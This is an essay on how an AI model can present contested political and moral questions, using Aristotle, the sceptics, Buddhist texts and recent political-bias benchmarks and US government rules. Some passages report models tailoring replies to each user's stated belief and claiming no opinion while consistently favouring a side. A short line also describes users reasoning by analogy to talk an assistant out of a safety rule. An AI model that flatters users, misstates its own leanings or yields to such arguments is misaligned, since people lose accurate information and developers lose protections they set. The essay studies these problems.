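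## How should an assistant set out a disputed question?

A parent who has found a reliable source on vaccine safety may then ask whether the state should make vaccination compulsory. Well-informed people disagree about that, so a better source won't settle it. Aristotle describes a method for such questions in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1145b2–7). We set down how things appear, work through the puzzles where appearances conflict, and then try to show that all the reputable opinions are true or, failing that, most of them and the most authoritative.

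Aristotle calls reputable opinions *endoxa*. In the *Topics*, he defines them as the opinions held by everyone, by most people or by the wise, meaning all of the wise, most of them, or the best known and most respected (100b21–23). Calling an opinion reputable means only that an inquiry has to deal with it, so a reputable opinion can still be false.

### Acting against one's better judgment

Aristotle states the method just before he uses it on *akrasia*, or acting against one's better judgment. Suppose a man who has decided to stop drinking pours himself another glass. Most people would say he knows he shouldn't but does it because he wants to. Socrates held that nobody acts against what he judges best, so the man must be ignorant of something. Aristotle writes that this view "plainly contradicts the observed facts", but he still asks what kind of ignorance it could be.

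Aristotle's answer depends on two senses of "know". A person can have knowledge without using it, as someone asleep or drunk does (1147a10–14). A man in the grip of desire can say "I shouldn't" without the thought affecting him, much as a drunk man can recite the verses of Empedocles. So most people are right that, in one sense, he knows he shouldn't. Socrates is also right that desire doesn't overpower knowledge in the full sense (1147b13–17).

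Aristotle's inquiry ends in a judgment that rejects some opinions. For example, he denies that a practically wise person can act against their own better judgment (1152a6–9). He says that we must refute some opinions and leave others standing, because solving the puzzle is discovering the truth (1146b6–8). He later adds that we should also explain why the false view looked true, since this makes people more confident in the true one (1154a22–26). An assistant that only lists the views on a question has completed just the first part of this method.

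### How far did Aristotle rely on the method?

The Greek word for "observed facts", *phainomena*, is also Aristotle's word for the appearances we set down at the start. In 1961 G. E. L. Owen argued that it sometimes means observations, as in astronomy, but here means what people commonly say. Nussbaum's *Saving Aristotle's appearances* (1981) also made the method central to Aristotle's philosophy. She translates *endoxa* as "the beliefs we hold", which leaves open who "we" are.

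According to Pereira, Jonathan Barnes named this approach "the method of the endoxa". Readers often credit Barnes with the complaint that it is conservative. An inquiry that starts from accepted opinions and tries to save as many as possible is unlikely to end far from them. Aristotle's treatment of slavery supports the complaint. In the *Politics* he reports that some people think slavery unjust and contrary to nature (1253b20–23). He grants that they are right in a way, because "slave" has two senses, and some people are slaves only by law while others, he claims, are slaves by nature (1255a3–7). He made the same move with "know", but here he uses it to save an indefensible opinion, and he doesn't ask what slaves thought.

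Other scholars doubt that Aristotle used the method widely. Frede, in *The Endoxon Mystique*, plays down its importance and argues that no other passage comes close to the pattern Aristotle sets out before discussing *akrasia*. Salmieri, in *Aristotle's Non-'Dialectical' Methodology in the Nicomachean Ethics*, opposes the common view that the whole *Ethics* works from accepted opinions. The passage on slavery suggests that Aristotle had the habit elsewhere, even if he rarely followed the full procedure. But the critics are surely right that he didn't treat every subject this way. After a long discussion of how bees reproduce, he says that the facts aren't yet clear, and that if they ever become clear, we should trust observation over theory (*Generation of Animals* 760b27–33).

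The same limit on the method is good for an assistant. If observation can settle part of a dispute, the assistant should look for observations before collecting opinions.

### A policy question worked through

An assistant needs to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, because they are settled in different ways. Aristotle doesn't make this distinction, and adding it to his method gives five steps.

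1. Set down what is known and what people say, including who holds each opinion.
2. Sort the disagreements into those about facts and those about values.
3. Where two opinions seem to conflict, check whether people are using a word in different senses.
4. Work out which opinions survive, and what is right in the others.
5. Explain why the opinions that failed were attractive.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Their three positions are to expand them broadly, to expand them with exemptions and to keep access as it is. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her town should permanently close its high street to cars, after a six-month trial. (The town and its figures are invented.)

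| What people say | What they disagree about | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The furniture seller says the closure hurts trade, and the café owners say it helps | Facts | Takings for each kind of shop, compared with the same months last year |
| Parents say the closure prevents accidents | Facts | Injuries on the high street and on the roads that took its traffic |
| Some say the town is now more accessible, others less | Partly the meaning of "accessible" | Asking who can get to what |
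| Some say a pleasant street justifies longer drives for others | Values | Asking who gains and who bears the cost |
| Some say the council shouldn't tell people how to travel | Values | Asking which other traffic rules they accept, and why |

During the trial, the cafés took 10 per cent more than last year and the furniture shop 15 per cent less. Each side was right about its own trade but wrong to generalise. "Accessible" has more than one sense, like "know" in Aristotle's example. The street is easier to use for a woman with a pram but harder for a man who can't walk the 200 metres from the nearest parking space.

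The accident figures are less clear. Injuries fell from nine to four on the high street but rose from three to six on the road that took its traffic. The total fell from twelve to ten, which could easily be chance with numbers this small. The parents' claim holds for the high street, but the figures don't yet establish it for the whole town. The assistant can also explain that the claim was convincing because parents saw the quiet street every day and had little reason to count accidents on the other road.

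It is often hard to tell whether a person's objection is about facts or values. A useful test is to ask whether they would still object if the facts turned out the other way. If the furniture seller would accept the closure once his sales recovered, he disagrees with the café owners about facts. If someone would still oppose it because they think people who can't walk far shouldn't suffer for other people's pleasure, their objection is about values, and sales figures can't resolve it. The assistant can still reason about that objection, for example by asking whether a free minibus would remove the unfairness.

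Closing the street during shopping hours, with exemptions for disabled drivers and deliveries, would save more of these opinions than either of the other two positions. It would keep most of the benefit to the cafés and let the man park near the shops, though it wouldn't satisfy people who think the council shouldn't interfere. An assistant shouldn't favour it just because it is in the middle. If the exemptions let in so many cars that accidents rose again, the parents wouldn't get what they wanted and the furniture seller would still be annoyed. Whether the assistant should also recommend a plan is a separate question, but it can at least tell the woman that the choice depends mainly on the accidents on the other road and on how much inconvenience one group should bear for another.

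### The many, the wise and false balance

Aristotle's definition of reputable opinions includes those of both the many and the wise, but it gives no rule for whom to follow when they disagree. He gives part of an answer later in the *Topics*, where he says people accept a doctor's view on medicine and a geometer's on geometry (104a33–37). In the *Politics* he adds that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook (1282a20–23). By these standards, a traffic engineer is the authority on where the cars will go, and the man who can't walk far is the best judge of how the closure affects his week.

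An assistant that ignores this division can fall into *false balance*, which means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance to the good journalistic habit of giving both sides, which goes wrong when reporters apply it to facts as well as opinions. If asked whether vaccines cause autism, an assistant should say that large studies have found no link and explain why people came to suspect one, rather than give each side a paragraph. It also shouldn't bring up false claims that the user hasn't raised and is unlikely to come across, because even a fact-checked falsehood can sway readers.

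The opposite mistake is to treat expert agreement on the facts as settling the policy. Doctors can establish how many cases of measles a compulsory vaccination programme would prevent, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how far the state may override a parent's refusal. On that question the many have as good a claim to be heard as doctors do.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether doubting users lead three small open models into false balance on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The users sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, and none of the models responded with false balance. On climate, Llama-3.1-8B used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the consensus with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. But the same model's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly less assertive, and its statements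 of basic climate facts weakened over five increasingly conspiratorial messages. Counting phrases is a crude measure, and larger models may behave differently, but the results suggest that good behaviour on one scientific question doesn't guarantee it on another.

### Views that are scarce in the text

A language model learns more from views that people write down often, but a view's frequency is a poor guide to whether it deserves consideration. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) observes that in everyday writing, as opposed to scientific writing, disreputable views are nearly as common as respectable ones. The views of people who write little, or who write in a language with little text online, may hardly appear at all.

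Aristotle says in the *Topics* that a paradoxical view deserves discussion if a famous philosopher holds it, but that it would be silly to bother when an ordinary person says something odd (104b19–24). That rule would include Socrates' view of *akrasia* but exclude a slave's view of slavery. The *Ethics* has a better rule, which is to examine the opinions that are most widespread or that seem to have some argument for them (1095a28–30). This would include an unknown person's view if they had a good reason for it.

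An assistant still has to find the reason. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no later step can restore a view that nobody collected. Giving minority opinions more weight doesn't help if they are missing, and even a very diverse group of raters can only choose among the answers they see. An assistant can partly make up for this by asking who a decision will affect and searching for what those people have said themselves. In the high street case, it might look for comments by delivery drivers, who are probably at work when the council meets. If it finds none, it should say so rather than invent a driver's opinion from what it associates with drivers.

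Post-training can also make a model reluctant to present views that are common in its training text. *POW* (2025) reports that most of the models it audited wouldn't or couldn't argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that are economically right-wing and socially liberal. The reluctance about authoritarianism is defensible. But support for both free markets and personal freedom is a mainstream position in many democracies, and an assistant must be able to state it well to set out a dispute about taxes.

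### Measuring whether an answer covers the range of views

Researchers have begun to measure how many views an answer includes. In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues called a model "Overton pluralistic" if its response includes every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. They distinguished Overton pluralism from steering a model toward one chosen perspective, and from matching how common each opinion is in a population.

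They counted an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Like Aristotle's definition, this one joins two standards with an "or", so a popular falsehood can count as reasonable. The simplest fix is to use the evidence standard for disputes about facts and the popularity standard for disputes about values.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a test with 60 questions and 1,208 people in the United States. Each person answered three questions, rated how well eight models' replies represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5, and its score is

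coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42 after adjustment for question difficulty. The score was only 0.69 even when a viewpoint needed just one of the eight models to cover it. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, and the other seven models covered none.

These scores make the models look worse than they are, because very few people held some of the viewpoints. About 60 people answered each question, and only one person seems to have held one of the six viewpoints on a universal basic income. GPT-4.1 covered only 4 of the 19 viewpoints on firing government workers, but 68 per cent of the participants held one of those four. An answer that covered all 19 would probably be unreadable. A person may also rate a fair survey of six views low because only a sixth of it is about their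 own.

Small groups are only part of the explanation, though. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted each viewpoint by its number of supporters, the average score rose only to 0.48. An imaginary model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher.

Models that covered more views also tended to look more politically slanted to other raters. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was moderate (−0.41), but it is based on seven models and could easily be chance. The pattern is plausible, since a bland answer can avoid offending people by not representing anyone's view. The researchers later used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how people would rate newer models on the 15 political questions. The predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models weren't clearly better.

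Training can help models cover more perspectives. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded models for matching a reference list of perspectives and for not repeating themselves. Their trained model with 3 billion parameters scored 37 per cent higher than a 20-billion-parameter model without this training. But other models wrote most of the reference perspectives before people reviewed them, so a view that those models missed would receive no reward.

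The reward formula also doesn't penalise answers for including views that nobody holds, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with *validity*, the share of the views in an answer that people really hold. If people hold six views, and an answer lists ten, including five of the six, its coverage is 83 per cent but its validity is 50 per cent. Models also have trouble counting views. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates on 100 topics, found that models often split one opinion into several, and that they put arguments on the wrong side when the writer conceded a point before rebutting it.

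Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke ordinary people's answers into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's reply included. The replies consistently included fewer once the user had revealed a belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains why a test that pools a model's answers to different users can miss this. If the reply to each user repeats what that user already believes, all the views appear somewhere in the model's output, but each user sees only one.

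A better test would have users on opposite sides ask an assistant the same question and then compare the replies. In the high street case, the furniture seller and a parent may reasonably get different opening paragraphs, since he asked about sales and she asked about safety. But both should learn that injuries fell on the high street and rose on the other road.

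## Should an assistant suspend judgment on disputed matters?

After setting out the sides of a dispute, an assistant can say which side it thinks is right or suspend judgment. Aristotle ends his inquiries with a verdict, but the Pyrrhonian sceptics tried not to reach one. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, sorts philosophers into those who believe they have found the truth, those who declare that nobody can find it, and the sceptics, who are still looking (I.1–4).

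Sextus describes scepticism as an ability to set opposing appearances and arguments against one another, find them equally convincing, and so suspend judgment and then become tranquil (I.8). Suspension of judgment (*epochē*) is a standstill of the mind, which neither rejects nor accepts anything (I.10). Sextus says that conflicting appearances troubled people, who hoped to find peace by working out which were true (I.12). The sceptics couldn't work it out, suspended judgment, and found peace anyway. He compares them to the painter Apelles, who failed to paint the foam on a horse's mouth, threw his sponge at the picture, and accidentally produced the effect he wanted (I.28–29).

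On this account, suspension of judgment (epochē) happens to people when the opposing arguments seem equally convincing, so nobody can do it on instruction. A person who finds one side clearly more convincing hasn't reached epochē, and neither has a model that leans one way on abortion but was trained not to say so.

Scholars disagree about which matters the sceptic suspends judgment on. Sextus grants that honey seems sweet and asks only whether it really is (I.20). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, the sceptic has no beliefs about philosophical, scientific or theoretical matters, and some interpreters think he has no beliefs at all.

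### Five ways to challenge any claim

Sextus also describes five "modes", or standard moves for bringing someone to suspend judgment (I.164–177). He credits them to the later sceptics, and the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius names Agrippa as their author. Suppose an assistant says that voting should be compulsory because low turnout makes governments unrepresentative. A sceptic could reply with any of the five modes.

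- *Disagreement*: people have argued about this for a long time without settling it.
- *Infinite regress*: the claim about turnout needs support, that support needs more support, and so on without end.
- *Relativity*: compulsory voting looks normal to an Australian who grew up with it and intrusive to an American.
- *Hypothesis*: if the assistant simply assumes that governments ought to be representative, an opponent can simply assume the opposite.
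- *Circularity*: if the assistant calls a government unrepresentative *because* few people voted, it can't use that to explain why low turnout matters.

The modes work just as well against the claim that the earth goes round the sun. Sextus would accept this, since he argues that they apply to every matter people investigate (I.169), but it means they can't help an assistant tell an open question from a settled one. They establish at most that justification has to stop somewhere. This is true of both sides in any dispute, but it doesn't follow that both are equally well supported.

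The modes are more useful for checking a draft. If an answer about compulsory voting assumes without argument that high turnout is good, the mode of hypothesis will expose the assumption.

### How does a sceptic act?

Ancient critics objected that a person without beliefs couldn't act. Someone with no view on whether bread is nourishing seems to have no reason to eat it. Diogenes Laertius repeats a story that Pyrrho took no care to avoid carts, cliffs or dogs, so his friends had to follow him to keep him safe (9.62). He also reports that a later sceptic denied that Pyrrho was so careless.

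Sextus replies that the sceptic acts on appearances without insisting that they are true (I.21–24). He uses his natural ability to perceive and think, eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty, follows the laws and customs of his country, and practises the skills he has learned. So a sceptical doctor can prescribe the usual treatment without a theory of why it works.

This reply explains how a sceptic can avoid carts and cliffs, but it is much weaker when the custom itself is in question. In *Against the Ethicists*, Sextus imagines a tyrant ordering the sceptic to do something unspeakable, and says that the sceptic will choose according to his ancestral laws and customs (11.162–166). Whether he chooses well then depends on whether the laws and customs he inherited happen to be decent.

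Pyrrhonists followed custom, and an assistant's closest equivalent is the habits it learned from its training text and post-training. If it followed those habits without judging them, it would keep any political slant they contained, so Pyrrhonism wouldn't make it neutral. An assistant also can't avoid acting, because even when it gives a balanced answer about compulsory voting, it has to put one argument first and choose which studies to mention.

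### Carneades and degrees of persuasiveness

Carneades (214–129 BCE) led the Academy, the school Plato founded, during its sceptical period. He agreed that no impression guarantees its own truth, but held that some are more persuasive than others and that people can act on those. In *Against the Logicians*, Sextus describes three grades of persuasive impression (7.166–189): those that are merely persuasive, those that also fit with everything else the person notices, and those that the person has thoroughly tested as well.

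How much testing is enough depends on what is at stake and how much time there is. Sextus reports that Carneades' school compared this to questioning one witness about a small matter and cross-examining several about a serious one. A man sees a coil in a dark room, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. He turns back, finds that it doesn't move, and begins to think it is a rope. Snakes can be stiff with cold in winter, so he prods it with a stick before he decides. But a man running from enemies who suspects an ambush in a ditch should avoid the ditch without stopping to check.

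Carneades is a better guide for an assistant than Sextus, at least on questions of fact. He would let it say that one answer is more likely than another and have it check more carefully when an error would do more harm.

A weakness of Carneades' scheme is that an impression can be persuasive for bad reasons. A claim may be persuasive to a model because it appeared often in the training text. Calibration tests can reveal this for questions with an answer key, but not for questions such as whether the state should force people to vote. Carneades may not have believed the scheme himself, since his followers disagreed about whether he held views of his own or only argued against the Stoics.

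Carneades could argue without revealing his own view. On an embassy to Rome in 155 BCE, he reportedly praised justice one day and argued against it the next. The elder Cato wanted the Senate to settle the embassy's business quickly so that the philosophers would go home.

### Belief, reticence and fairness

Carneades' audience in Rome could tell that he argued both sides well, but not what he thought. People who ask for a neutral assistant often confuse three separate things.

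| | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Having no belief | Leaning toward neither side | Make the assistant choose many times, in varied wording, and see which side it favours |
| Reticence | Keeping one's opinion to oneself | Ask for the opinion |
| Fairness | Treating the sides by the same standards | Swap the sides and compare the replies |

An assistant can have any one of these without the others. A good judge may privately think a law is foolish and still give both parties a proper hearing. A columnist can announce her view and then state the opposing case so well that her opponents quote it. An assistant can decline to give an opinion on gun control but describe one side in detail and the other in only one sentence.

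The difference between having no belief and not stating one also matters for honesty. In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) approves of an assistant saying that it has no opinions on affirmative action when asked about it. That may be untrue of a model that consistently favours one side when it has to choose. A reply such as "I'd rather not take a side on this" is safer because it is true whether or not the model favours a side.

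One of the two main reasons for reticence is the assistant's influence, and neither reason comes from Sextus. OpenAI considers forming opinions a core part of human autonomy, and says that the assistant's goal is to assist humanity rather than shape it. Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum, and an assistant's stated opinion moves one voter in a hundred from No to Yes. Those 100,000 switched votes change the margin by 200,000, or two percentage points. A newspaper columnist with the same opinion would probably move fewer than a thousand voters.

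The other reason is trust. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. One of the character traits it has trained into its models is a reluctance to give opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control.

Both reasons apply even when one side has much better arguments, whereas Sextus suspends judgment only because the arguments seem equal. He also doesn't share the companies' concern about influencing people. At the end of the *Outlines* he says that the sceptic, out of love for humanity, wants to cure people of their rash opinions, and uses weak arguments on people whose case is mild (III.280–281). Choosing arguments for their effect on listeners is a way of steering them, which OpenAI's document forbids.

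I find the argument from influence stronger than the argument from trust. People can trust an assistant for bad reasons, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues they often called a flattering model fair. But reticence only partly reduces influence, because an assistant's choice of words and examples also influences people. Reticence also makes fairness more important, since a user who hears no opinion has less warning of a slant.

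### Company rules and government rules

Under the Model Spec of October 2025, the assistant should follow the evidence on factual questions. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context and perspectives without taking a stance, but say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It should describe the strongest arguments for each significant view, and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. It should write a one-sided argument when a user asks for one. Refusing to discuss a subject merely because it is controversial counts as an agenda of its own, since silence favours the status quo.

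Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override the default, and the document allows a business to make the assistant argue against affirmative action without telling users. In 2026 OpenAI drew attention to a stricter promise it makes for ChatGPT itself, that it will never deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions. When OpenAI compared its rules with public opinion, people largely agreed with the principle of objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

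On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the AI models the US government buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by White House budget director Vought (2025), quotes both. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful about facts and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools, and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

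In his memo, Vought told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, user guides and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them too. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

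Agencies spent 2026 putting this into practice. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter saying that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a standard contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections. The agency issued the clause around the start of October, and some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon then sent its own guidance to its purchasing officials (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

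A news summary from Taiwan, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), describes a protest letter from the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others. The alliance called the draft's standards vague and said that models cannot be perfectly accurate because their answers are probabilistic. It asked instead for a requirement to make commercially reasonable efforts.

The complaint about vagueness seems fair. The order forbids *intentional* slant, but a model can pick up a slant from its training text without anyone intending it, and the principle doesn't define how much is too much. The point about probability is weaker, because a contract could set an acceptable error rate. No wording can remove the conflict of interest that arises because the party in office is involved in most of the disputes on which its officials would judge a model's neutrality.

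### Testing for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

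Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than the earlier ones. All the models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

That asymmetry may come partly from the questions. On immigration, the mildly liberal question asks why conservatives oppose people coming over the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. Good answers should differ because only the first question is about motives. OpenAI also wrote the standard and supplied the models and the grader. Its test mixes reticence with fairness, since a reply that gives an opinion loses marks even if it treats both sides well.

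OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a hundred were political (an invented figure), up to 1 per cent of the political replies could still show signs of bias.

Anthropic's test of November 2025 comes closer to measuring fairness alone. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it, across 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. The test separately measured how often each model refused and how often it acknowledged the other side. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side most often, in 46 per cent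 of replies, and refused 5 per cent of the time.

The ranking isn't quite fair, because Anthropic gave its own models, but not GPT-5 or Gemini, hidden instructions that included guidance on even-handedness. The test covered single replies, mostly about American politics. The results also don't show which side a model favoured when it failed. If the score is the share of even-handed pairs, Opus 4.1 failed on about 68 pairs and GPT-5 on about 149. A model whose 68 failures all helped one party would be more partisan than one whose 149 failures were split evenly between the parties.

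Using an AI grader seems less of a problem than one might expect, since GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. But graders can agree and still share a blind spot, so it also helps to look at where they disagree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one merely called the issue complex and never did what the user asked. GPT-5 was in effect accepting reticence as fairness, and Claude was right to fail those pairs.

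Another way to measure slant is to ask users. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly saw left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Asking users doesn't depend on a developer's definition of bias, but it measures how an answer looks, and users can see slant in an accurate report of an unwelcome fact or mistake vagueness for fairness.

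Newer results don't suggest that the problem has gone away. 商傳媒 also summarises a 2026 Washington Post analysis of chatbots' answers on about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent, and never gave only a right-leaning view. With so few issues, each one changes the result by more than three percentage points. Such figures are also hard to interpret unless they separate questions of value from questions of fact on which one party is wrong. Even so, they contrast with the high scores of 2025. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when a user asks what should happen.

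In March 2026 OpenAI also released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as possible. It reports that its newer models follow the document more closely than its older ones, though part of the gain comes from judging the older models by newer rules.

### Can an assistant be neutral at all?

Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be completely neutral. Training data, design choices and users' expectations all bring in political assumptions, and any definition of neutrality favours some views over others. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they hold that neutrality can still come in degrees, so developers can try to approximate it. A model can refuse to answer, present several reasonable views, or say openly that an answer takes a side. A developer can publish how it handles political questions, and society can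 make sure that people can choose from a range of assistants.

The argument that complete neutrality is impossible is convincing. To present "both sides" of immigration policy, someone has to decide that there are two and which positions are too marginal to include. But fairness requires less than that. We can check whether an assistant demands the same quality of evidence from supporters and opponents of a border wall without first finding a viewpoint that favours nobody.

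Of these approximations, refusal is the easiest to apply but usually the least helpful, because a user who wants to understand the dispute learns nothing from it. A choice of assistants limits any one company's influence, but people may choose the assistant that already agrees with them. Openness about taking a side has the fewest drawbacks, because a user who knows that an answer takes a side can look for the other side.

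### When suspending judgment is a mistake

Sextus says we shouldn't yet assent to a view merely because we can't refute the argument for it. Before the founder of a philosophical school was born, he says, the school's argument was already sound but nobody had noticed it. In the same way, a good argument against today's view may exist undiscovered (I.33–34).

This would justify suspending judgment about anything, including whether vaccines cause autism. It fails because undiscovered arguments could turn up on either side. Suppose a scientist is 90 per cent sure of a claim and is waiting for a new study. She might expect a nine-in-ten chance that it will raise her confidence to 95 per cent and a one-in-ten chance that it will lower it to 45. Her expected confidence is then

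0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 per cent,

which is what she has already. If she expected the study to lower her confidence on average, she should have lowered it before the study appeared. The mere possibility of a counterargument gives her no reason to drop to 50 per cent.

Language models make it easier to mistake an available argument for a strong one. Sextus mentions Anaxagoras's argument that snow is black because it is frozen water and water is black (I.33). A model can produce equally weak arguments for almost any conclusion within seconds, in excellent prose. Giving them as much space as sound arguments would be false balance.

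On many political questions, the evidence leans one way but isn't conclusive. Most studies find that rent control reduces the supply of rented housing, and most find that immigrants to the United States are less likely to go to prison than people born there. Each finding is inconvenient for one side of American politics. An assistant should report both and say how strong the evidence is. It can then leave open whether protecting current tenants is worth having fewer homes to rent, or how many immigrants a country should admit. Anthropic's test could penalise this, because a model asked for the research behind each side of a lopsided question can't supply equally strong evidence for both unless it invents some or leaves some out.

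Basic moral questions are harder, because no study settles them. Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no moral or empirical consensus. But whether people agree is a poor guide on its own. An assistant in ancient Athens would have found broad agreement that slavery was acceptable. When some people did object, the owners' disagreement was no reason to think the question was balanced, because the owners profited from their answer.

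OpenAI says the assistant should speak plainly about violations of fundamental human rights. This gives the right result on slavery and genocide but doesn't settle abortion, where one side appeals to the rights of the woman and the other to those of the foetus. Treating slavery as a closed question and abortion as an open one is itself a moral judgment, and I think it is the right one. Defenders of slavery had to treat the interests of the people they enslaved as if they hardly counted, while people on both sides of the abortion debate can take everyone's interests seriously and still disagree about what a foetus is owed. An assistant that keeps its views on abortion to itself can explain this difference when a user asks why it was so definite about slavery.

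## Can an assistant hold right views without clinging to them?

An assistant that calls slavery wrong holds a view, at least in the sense that it asserts one thing and denies another. Early Buddhist texts treat views as both necessary and dangerous. The Pali word for a view, *diṭṭhi*, literally means "seeing" but usually refers to an opinion, often one held with attachment.

In MN 117 the Buddha puts right view first on the eightfold path, because people have to recognise a wrong view as wrong before they can try to give it up. In *The Great Forty*, a translation of this discourse, his examples of wrong view include the beliefs that good and bad actions have no results and that there is no next world. He gives the opposite beliefs as examples of right view.

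The Aṭṭhakavagga, a group of poems in the *Suttanipāta*, seems to conflict with this. In Sn 4.8 (translated on Access to Insight as the *Pasura Sutta*), the Buddha describes a debater who roars for an opponent, like a strong man fed on royal food. The loser grieves, the winner grows haughty, and neither becomes purer. The Buddha advises people to stay out of debates, since the only goal of debating is praise.

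In Sn 4.12 the Buddha describes debaters who call each other fools for rejecting their doctrines. If rejecting someone else's doctrine makes a man a fool, they are all fools, and if holding a view makes a man wise, they are all wise. This isn't relativism, because the Buddha also says that the truth is one and that people who know it don't argue about it. *The Lesser Array* explains in a note to the poem that he accepts that some statements fit reality better than others. He objects to becoming entrenched in a view, which leads to conceit and conflict whether or not the view is true.

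The best-known passage is the raft simile in MN 22. A man on a dangerous shore ties grass and branches into a raft and paddles across a river. He would be foolish to carry the raft on his head afterwards. The Buddha says his teaching, like the raft, is for crossing over, and that his listeners should let go even of good teachings, and certainly of bad ones.

Just before this, he compares the teaching to a water-snake. A man who grabs the snake by the tail gets bitten, while one who pins it with a forked stick and takes it by the neck is safe. People who study the teaching to win arguments are like the man who grabs the tail. *The Water-Snake Simile* concludes from the two similes that a person must hold the raft properly until the far shore. It contrasts this with the Diamond Sūtra, a later text, in which one must let go of the raft to cross. The first reading fits MN 22 much better, since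 a man who let go in midstream would probably drown.

The discourse opens with a monk named Ariṭṭha, who let go too early. He claimed that the acts the Buddha called obstacles weren't obstacles. The ancient commentary suggests he reasoned that since monks may enjoy soft carpets, they may also enjoy sex. The Buddha called him a worthless man. Users sometimes try the same kind of argument on an assistant, starting from a harmless exception and reasoning by analogy toward dropping a safety rule.

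### Three readings

On the simplest reading, right view is a set of true statements that correct false ones. This reading fits the examples in MN 117 but doesn't explain why anyone should let go of a true statement.

A second reading is that all views get in the way, including right ones. It relies mainly on the poems of the Aṭṭhakavagga. Because other discourses mention these poems, some scholars think they are the oldest part of the canon and so the closest to what the Buddha originally taught. But the mentions prove only that the poems are older than those discourses. *Truths with Consequences* objects that this kind of reading would turn the four noble truths into subjective opinions, with no special authority for someone who wants to end suffering.

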